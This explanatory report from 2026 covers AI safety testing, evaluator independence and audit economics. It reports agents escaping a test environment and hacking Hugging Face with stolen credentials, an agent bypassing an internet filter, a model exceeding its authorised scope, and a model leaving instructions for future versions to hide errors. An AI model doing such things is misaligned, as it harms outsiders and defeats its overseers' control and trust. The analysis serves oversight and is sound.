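In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the newspaper's interviews with eight people, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, and that testing was less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* notes that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". These accounts all rely on the same Financial Times report, so they do not confirm one another.

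Testing can be shorter without being worse. An update to a familiar model may need less work than GPT-4 did, and many tests that once took people weeks now take software hours. Other work is harder to speed up, because testers learn to draw out hidden abilities by trial and error, and laboratory studies take time to complete. The complaint that testing had become less thorough suggests that efficiency does not fully explain the shorter tests, but OpenAI has not published a list of what testers left undone.

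The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers and surveys them about their practices. Two developers reported the longest continuous access they gave any outside evaluator before a release, and both chose "more than two weeks" from a list that also offered more than three weeks and more than five. OpenAI told the institute that outside tests finished only after a period of broad use within the company. Tests that finish then can still protect customers, but they come too late to prevent an accident during that internal use.

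### Commitments that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks could limit the race if developers kept to them even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

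There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Once a rival has released a model that helps attackers, withholding a similar one may protect few people while the more careful company loses business. The clause might also deter rivals from releasing such models, since they would know that any advantage from carelessness would be brief.

The main weakness is that each developer judges only the risk it adds. Suppose the first careless release raises the yearly chance of severe harm by 5 percentage points, and four other developers then add half a point each. Each of the four can call its own addition small, but together they add 2 points. The company that wants to release also decides whether it has met the conditions.

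Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, too, the leader can be cautious only in proportion to its lead.

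The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute is not neutral, because it works to reduce extreme risks from AI, though seven outside experts assigned the grades. The reviewers may also overestimate what the old promises were worth. A promise to stop alone is hard to keep, and rivals who doubt it have no reason to slow down.

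By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest agreements as a way out of a dangerous race. But no company had offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause.

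### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 after an accident. During a test in July, its agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

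In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the work on its next model, Astra, and on hacking abilities stayed suspended until it could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and said the new measures were not only a response to the attack. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying in a briefing that staff could not proceed until the training runs met the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing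 GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

A second pause followed that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

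On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release, although OpenAI was already under close scrutiny at the time.

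Two months later, OpenAI said it had accepted competitive losses by pausing in September. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a news article about the statement, reports that OpenAI also asked leading developers to adopt shared safety thresholds so that careful companies would not be commercially disadvantaged. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the pause as a sacrifice. Models from Anthropic and Google competed for first place on the Artificial Analysis index in November, which fits OpenAI's claim of losses, but the rankings could have changed for other reasons.

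### The California suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about it. The Los Angeles Times reports that he attributes the July attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A court would have to find evidence of that motive in the company's decisions, because an accident alone does not show that haste caused it.

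According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading safety statements and accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people and that the potential harm outweighs its social value. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of profits from any misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

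OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, according to Broadband Breakfast. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

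### What liability, publicity and customers contributed

The suit cannot have caused the summer pauses, and neither can the investigative subpoena, which Bonta's office served only in October. OpenAI may still have acted with lawsuits in mind, since a break-in at another company creates an obvious and immediate legal risk. The size of any award is uncertain. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents that Bonta cites as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the civil penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A different way of counting could produce a far larger sum, and repaying profits or changing how it tests models could cost OpenAI much more.

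Unless the law punishes concealment, the suit may also make developers less willing to report accidents. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own report to the attorney general and covers times when the company lost control of agents during testing, so it does not mean 80 confirmed attacks. A company that keeps poor records, or reports only what it must, gives a prosecutor less evidence.

Public criticism of OpenAI's shorter tests and competitor clause led to no known reversal, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, came after incidents that affected identifiable outsiders. Publicity about a concrete accident may put more pressure on a company than criticism of its policies. But the incidents also gave OpenAI's staff direct evidence that their safeguards had failed, so the timing doesn't show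 how much the publicity mattered.

Concern about customers was probably the main reason for OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that lets an agent work on its systems doesn't want one that exceeds its authority, so a faulty release could have reduced sales. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. By contrast, when OpenAI shortened its tests in 2025, customers could see the new abilities they were buying but not what testers had skipped, which gave the company a commercial reason to put speed first. The published accounts don't include the sales forecasts or internal discussions that would show how much these considerations influenced OpenAI.

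### Why silence should reveal bad results

Customers might push developers towards better testing if they treated missing results as bad news. In economic theory, competition should then lead nearly every company to publish its results. Suppose every developer has taken the same safety test, all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and nobody can falsify a score. If no developer publishes, customers assume each scored the average, 50. Every developer that scored above 50 then gains by publishing.

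Customers now know that the silent developers scored below 50, so they assume an average of 25. Developers above 25 then publish too, the assumed average falls again, and so on. In the end, only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

It stops early if publishing is costly or if customers don't know who took the test:

| Situation | Who stays silent | Score that customers assume |
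|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a result and publishing is free | Only a developer with a score of 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs a developer as much as losing 15 points | Developers below 30 | 15 |
| Half the developers have a result, and customers can't tell which half | All without a result, and those with a result below 41 | 41 |

In the second case, disclosure would reduce the value of a developer with a score of 30 to 15 points, which is what customers would assume if it disclosed nothing. Such losses can come from spending staff time, revealing secrets to competitors, and giving future opponents in court evidence of known faults.

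In the third case, customers cannot tell developers that are hiding bad results from those that never ran the test. Only 29% of the developers that report no result are concealing a low score, so customers cannot penalize the whole group severely without being unfair to the rest. If testing is optional, a developer that expects a bad result may skip the test.

When customers can't compare developers' results, a published score reveals little, so they have less reason to distrust a company that publishes nothing. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests may look safer than one that refuses 85%, but the first model's developer may have tried easier requests. A developer can also choose the most flattering of several tests, much as it can use private testing on Arena to choose the best of several variants.

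Late reports also weaken the pressure to publish test results. Customers often choose a model in its first weeks, before they can tell whether a missing report is late or will never come. A developer can therefore make its sales before it publishes the results.

### What developers disclose in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) partly tests the argument. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items about training data, computing, model tests, use and other matters. It was still the latest edition when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) discussed it in October 2026.

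The average score was about 41 out of 100, so companies on average left out well over half of the information the index covers. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Such low scores would be rare if unravelling worked, that is, if companies disclosed information because others would otherwise assume the worst.

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025, partly because the method changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) applied stricter criteria to several items and added companies that had not taken part before. Six companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025 lost between 2 and 37 points, so the newcomers do not explain the whole decline, though the stricter criteria might. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon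 emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Overlap between training data and test questions can inflate scores, and no company adequately disclosed it. The developer with the least overlap should gain by publishing the figure, since it would make its scores more believable. The lack of disclosure suggests that customers don't reward the information enough to make publishing it worthwhile, or that developers haven't measured the overlap. Companies tended to publish test results for capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

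The index measures disclosure, not quality, so it can't show whether the silent companies had worse results. A company may withhold information about its training data, for example, to protect trade secrets or avoid copyright claims.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business buyers ask for documentation. But only four companies sold mainly to businesses, and they differ from the others in many ways. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

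Missing safety documents are also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no safety framework. Its expert reviewers disagreed about the lack of evidence on how some of these companies treat whistleblowers. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation. Customers with less time and expertise can hardly be expected to draw firmer conclusions from missing information.

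Even a published document can omit relevant information. Google told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary it released with the model. The changes may have been harmless, but readers of the summary could not have known that the released version differed from the tested one.

A legal duty to publish the same information removes some of this ambiguity, because a company that stays silent is then breaking a rule. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Companies that had signed the European code scored slightly higher on the 2025 transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

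## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A law can make a developer publish a test report, but whoever writes the report may have a reason to slant it in the developer's favor. Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for their next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall the case of Enron, an American energy company. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

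### The evaluator's choice

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a model. It can report the fault plainly, or it can be lenient and play the fault down. Leniency pays if

*(k_L − k_H) · V > x · L*

Here *k_L* is the chance of keeping the client after a lenient report, *k_H* is the chance after an honest one, and *V* is the value of the client's future fees. *x* is the chance that someone exposes the lenient report, and *L* is what the evaluator then loses in fines, other work and reputation.

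Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of keeping a client after a lenient report and a 50% chance after an honest one, and future fees from that client are worth $5 million. A lenient report then raises its expected fees by $2 million (0.4 × $5 million). If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty must exceed $40 million to outweigh that gain.

Few specialised evaluators could pay so much. METR, one of the best known, received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). If an evaluator could lose at most $10 million, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 20%.

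An evaluator may stand to lose more than its fee. A consulting firm may do other business with the same client, and if an unwelcome report put $50 million of that business at the same risk, the penalty would have to exceed $440 million. A nonprofit that charges nothing could still lose access to the developer's next model, and Brundage and colleagues observe that this risk can pressure evaluators to avoid unwelcome findings.

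The formula describes a deliberate choice, but bias can also be unconscious. An evaluator that gives the client the benefit of every doubt may never notice that it is being lenient, so the threat of a penalty would do little to deter it. The market can also favour lenient evaluators without anyone changing their behaviour. With yearly renewals at the rates above, a lenient evaluator that started with 100 clients would have about 59 after five years, while an honest one would have three.

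### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required plants in polluting industries to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the others under the old system.

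The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not withhold or reduce it.
3. Independent technicians returned to a random selection of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59% were. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

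Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period. They reported more truthfully under the new rules but continued to under-report under the old ones, so their skill or character can't explain the difference.

Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the plants with the highest emissions, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Honest reports therefore changed what plants did partly because the regulator was ready to act on them.

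In the evaluator's formula, random assignment and central payment bring *k_L − k_H* close to zero because the plant no longer chooses its auditor. Re-checks raise *x*. The bonus raises *L* because an inaccurate auditor loses it, and unlike a fixed fee, it rewards careful work.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the parts together, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. The central fee was also higher than the usual market price, so some auditors may have been able to afford proper measurements for the first time. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

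### Credit ratings

Finance offers evidence about payment from a much larger market. Companies and banks that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and S&P to rate how likely the bonds are to be repaid. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of many of the same bonds.

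*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers in 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose, which closed the gap. They rose most for bonds likely to bring in larger fees and for lower-quality bonds, as one would expect if fees were the cause. S&P may have changed in other ways in 1974, but such a change would also have to explain this pattern.

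Agencies also gave more generous ratings where the rules left room for judgement. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds sold in layers of different risk. A leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger share of a bundle than its own statistical model supported. Experts may have good reasons to depart from a model, but the bundles with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most.

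Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that where a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P issued higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less well. An issuer that can turn to another agency can more credibly threaten to leave, which widens the gap between *k_L* and *k_H*.

Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that the ratings of S&P, which is paid by the companies it rates, became more informative once Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. Egan-Jones provided a second opinion that the companies couldn't influence, which made it easier to notice when S&P's rating was generous.

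### What carries over to AI

The lesson about choice applies most directly to AI. A developer that picks its evaluators and can drop them has the same power over them as a Gujarat factory had over its auditor. In one respect the developer has more power, because most outside evaluation of AI is voluntary. It can often drop an honest evaluator without finding another, which a factory could not do with its auditor.

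Random assignment is harder to copy because there are so few evaluators. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise, with Apollo concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a lottery across all of them could pick one without the relevant expertise. A lottery within one speciality might have only two or three entrants, few enough for a developer to build friendly relationships with all of them.

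A scarcity of evaluators also makes them harder to punish. If only three organisations can do a certain kind of test, barring one of them removes a third of the capacity, so a regulator may hesitate. But scarcity also protects honest evaluators, because a developer that must have the test done can't easily replace them. The evidence from Fitch suggests that this protection would fade as more evaluators enter the market, unless somebody other than the developer chooses among them.

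The re-check is the hardest part of the Gujarat design to apply to AI. A technician can measure the dust from a chimney again the same week. Emissions vary from day to day, but a run of low readings from one auditor soon looks suspicious. Credit ratings have a slower check, since bonds eventually default or get repaid. An evaluator who plays down a model's dangerous ability may never be found out, because years can pass before anyone misuses it.

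Some AI tests are easy to repeat. If the developer keeps a copy of the tested version, a second team can run the same questions under the same settings and compare scores. But judgements about what a model could do with better prompting depend on the testers' skill, so a second team may reach a different answer in good faith. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of evaluators.

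A re-check that sometimes faults honest reports is a weaker deterrent to leniency. Suppose it catches 5% of lenient reports but also wrongly faults 2% of honest ones. Leniency then adds only 3 percentage points to the risk of punishment, so the penalty in the example has to rise from $40 million to about $67 million. Honest evaluators would also face a 2% risk of that penalty on every job, and some would refuse the work.

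A central body could test evaluators on a problem whose answer it already knows. It could train a model to have a particular fault, place it among the models under test, and pay a bonus to evaluators who find and report the fault, just as a company can hide check questions among a rater's ordinary items. The bonus would reward both effort and skill. However, the test would show little about faults that nobody yet knows how to create on purpose, and evaluators might recognise an artificial one.

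### Ways of paying

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to the current mix of donations and payments from developers. The table lists them alongside those two sources and adds the likely effect of each on the evaluator's choice.

| Who pays | Effect on the motive for leniency | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Leaves it in place | The evaluator fears losing the contract |
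| Philanthropic donors | Removes the need for fees | Donors have interests of their own and may stop giving |
| All developers, through a levy | Stops a single developer from withholding money | The body that runs the fund may favour evaluators its members like |
| Regulator, from a pooled fund | Removes it if the regulator also assigns the evaluator | Politicians may interfere, and officials may lack expertise |
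| Insurer | Replaces it with a motive for accuracy | The insurer cares only about harms it covers |
| Business customers | Favours accuracy about the customers' own uses | Each customer waits for another to pay |

A developer that no longer pays its evaluator can still influence it by choosing who gets the work. Suppose a levy pays for every evaluation, but each developer picks its evaluator from an approved list. The evaluator in the earlier example still has a 90% chance of repeat work after a lenient report and a 50% chance after an honest one, so it gains as much from leniency as before. A fund that both pays evaluators and assigns their work removes this gain.

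A levy need not be large. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, more than seven times the contributions METR received in 2024. But developers would probably try to influence who ran the fund. A fixed annual sum would also give evaluators no reason to work harder, so the fund would need to re-check their work or measure its quality in some other way.

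Koivula and Tlaie cite an older example of shared funding. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection bodies. The owners had good reason to want strict inspections because an explosion would destroy their own plants. An AI developer's mistakes may mostly harm outsiders, so a fund controlled by developers would have less reason to be strict.

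Brundage and colleagues favour closer study of payment by insurers or regulators, because both could reward evaluators for accuracy instead of for satisfying clients. They don't recommend any payment model, since there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The Gujarat results support central payment combined with assignment and re-checks, but don't show whether a government, an industry body or a charity should run the system.

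### Who pays now

METR relies on donations. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Commitments may cover several years, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the $13.6 million it received in 2024, but donors clearly expect METR to grow. When OpenAI asked for an outside account of the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a contractor worked on it, and METR said it took no payment from OpenAI.

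METR still depends on free access from developers. It says on its website that it uses this access for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing it could also reduce METR's donations, since donors would presumably be less eager to fund an evaluator that could no longer test the leading models.

Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. The funding lets it turn down a difficult client for a while, but its investors will want a return. It has a strong reason to be accurate if most of its sales come from banks and law firms deciding which model to buy, but it faces the choice described above if developers become its main clients.

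In September 2026, Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and chose to pay it directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards, and assessing whether they behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The fee that Anthropic will pay Accenture is not public.

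*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI. A damaging report about Claude could upset Anthropic and worry the clients for whom Accenture has installed it.

Accenture is large enough that it doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to its press release announcing the partnership. Even $200 million a year, a fifth of the five-year plan, is under 0.3% of that. Accenture could also pay a $40 million penalty, and it has roughly 9,000 clients who might think less of it after a scandal. But Arthur Andersen was also a large firm with many clients, and the risk to its reputation did not stop it from protecting Enron.

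Anthropic has conceded that its arrangement is a stopgap. It said it was paying because the work was urgent and there was no settled funding system, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic had already proposed this in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The contract is not exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators.

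On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the independence required of embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the minimum conditions. Leading AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial dealings with it, and the evaluator should accept no reward that depends on its findings. Accenture's use of Claude Code appears to breach the condition on other commercial dealings. Nothing in the published terms suggests Accenture's pay depends on its findings.

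In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator, and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes how the publication terms in these agreements also affect how independent the evaluators can be.

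The comparison between Moody's and S&P could be repeated with METR and Accenture, since both are at the same developer. If both assessed the same version of Claude on the same questions, and Accenture's conclusions were consistently milder, payment would be one plausible reason. The two teams would have to agree on the questions beforehand, since otherwise their findings might differ only because they looked at different things.

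### Independence beyond money

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still have close ties to that developer. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well placed to evaluate models.

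In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that published an open letter on embedded evaluation. He describes a pattern in which wealthy donors invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He asks whether the public would trust an oil-safety group with the same links to BP and Shell.

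Bak-Coleman borrows his standard from METR's own policy on conflicts of interest. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a staff member's conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks many people would answer yes for the field as a whole, even if individuals have sold their shares or donors have moved their stakes into charities.

His evidence shows that the ties exist, but not that they have changed any finding. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might prefer gentle reports on Anthropic and harsh ones on its rivals, while a donor who fears dangerous AI might reward alarming reports on everyone. In the formula, the donor replaces the client, and the evaluator gains by reporting whatever the donor wants to hear.

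Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and that staff wait before moving between industry and audit work, in either direction. The field is small, so the waiting period could exclude a large share of its specialists. If 30 of 300 specialists arrived from developers each year, a two-year ban on all audit work would keep 60 of them idle at any time. A rule that barred people only from assessing their former employer would exclude far fewer, though they might still assess friends who had moved from that employer to other companies. Statutes can impose such rules on every evaluator, including those that would not sign a voluntary code.

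### When the evaluator uses the developer's model

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to read records, run tests and judge answers. If the evaluator's model is the same as the one under test, or closely related to it, both may fail to detect the same fault. An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to the developer could therefore still miss the same faults as the developer.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales:

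- Who controls the auditor. Self-review gets 0, a separate organisation that the audited company pays gets 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3.
- How much technology the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, such as the underlying model, its training data, tools and safety filters. A human who repeats a check independently gets 3.
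- Who could have altered the evidence. An AI agent's own account of its actions gets 0, and records that nobody could have fabricated even before they were stored get 3.

The whole audit gets the lowest of its three grades. An auditor with perfect legal independence would get a 0 if it relied on the agent's own account. On the control scale, Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would earn a 2. METR takes no payment but would still not reach a 3, because developers invite it in and it can't enforce its access.

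Ghanem and Al-Bander use a result from statistics to show why adding more AI checkers may achieve little. If *n* checkers make mistakes with a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth only

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent checkers. With *ρ* = 0.5, nine checkers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an earlier study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about two independent votes, so buying models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes.

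They also borrow a model from safety engineering, where a shared part can make two supposedly separate systems fail together. Let *γ* be the chance that a fault falls into a blind spot that all the related models share, and *q* the chance that each model misses it for reasons of its own. The chance that all *k* of them miss the fault is

*γ + (1 − γ) · q^k*

With *γ* = 10% and *q* = 20%, one model misses 28% of faults and two related models together miss 13.6%. Adding more related models brings the figure closer to 10% but never below it. If the first model were instead paired with an unrelated one that also misses 28%, and their errors were independent, the two would together miss only 28% × 28%, or 7.8%.

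This advantage depends on the unrelated model being good enough. If it missed half of all faults, the pair would miss 14%, slightly more than the two related models. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that faults that are hard for every model would also make the errors correlated, even between models that share no parts.

The paper applies the approach to a hypothetical AI agent that handles purchasing. In this example, a conventional internal audit reveals 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The audit uses a human team, a second agent from the same model family and logs kept by the provider. The 5.9% figure is illustrative because it depends on the paper's chosen assumptions, including that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first agent.

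Evaluators of the leading models have few good alternatives. The strongest unrelated models usually belong to the developer's competitors, and a developer is unlikely to let an evaluator send its confidential records to a rival's servers. An open-weight model run on the evaluator's own computers would keep the records private but may miss more. People could repeat the most important checks to protect against shared blind spots, but this would take many more hours from the same few hundred specialists.

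## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator with its own money and AI tools can still report only on what a developer lets it see. The developer usually decides which systems an evaluator may examine, whom it may talk to, what it may publish and whether it may come back. Each of these decisions can change the published findings, even if the evaluator is honest.

### How control of access shapes findings

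Suppose a developer completed ten training runs last year, and in one of them the model learned to hide its mistakes. An evaluator that examines three runs picked at random has a 30% chance of examining that one. If the developer knows about the fault and picks the three runs itself, the chance may be zero, and the evaluator will truthfully report that it found nothing wrong. The same thing can happen by accident if the developer offers its best-documented runs, because those may be the ones that went smoothly.

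A developer may also insist on approving the evaluator's staff. This lets it exclude people who are a security risk, but it could also exclude a specialist who has criticised the company. Specialists who hope for future approval then have a reason to avoid criticising it.

Interviews matter because a developer's internal records are vast, and employees know which ones are important. An employee who has noticed a problem will be less willing to mention it if the employer chose the interviewees and can find out what each one said.

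Redaction weakens critical findings more than favourable ones. If a report concludes that a developer's safeguards work, the developer won't dispute it, and few readers will ask for the evidence. A report that the safeguards fail is easy to dismiss when the evidence has been redacted.

Short agreements strengthen all these pressures. An evaluator that works under six-week agreements must be invited back eight or nine times a year. One with a three-year agreement can publish several critical reports before it needs a new invitation.

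### Why evaluators want to work inside developers

Outside testing used to focus on models nearly ready for release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test for deception, hacking ability and other risks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model's final version is not enough. A model may do serious harm during internal use, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test,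 supports the argument.

Training records can also show why a model did well on a test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* relays an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. A model that lets people switch it off during a test may accept being switched off in general, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that test. Only someone who can see the training data can tell which explanation is correct.

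Some behaviour is also easiest to see during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI found and published this without an embedded evaluator, but outsiders can't know how many similar findings a developer has kept to itself.

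METR tried a wider form of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the notes a model writes while working out an answer), and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies had approved which non-public details it could disclose. A company could therefore keep an embarrassing non-public detail out of the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a new model is due for release, so that a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model internal.

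### Six days at OpenAI

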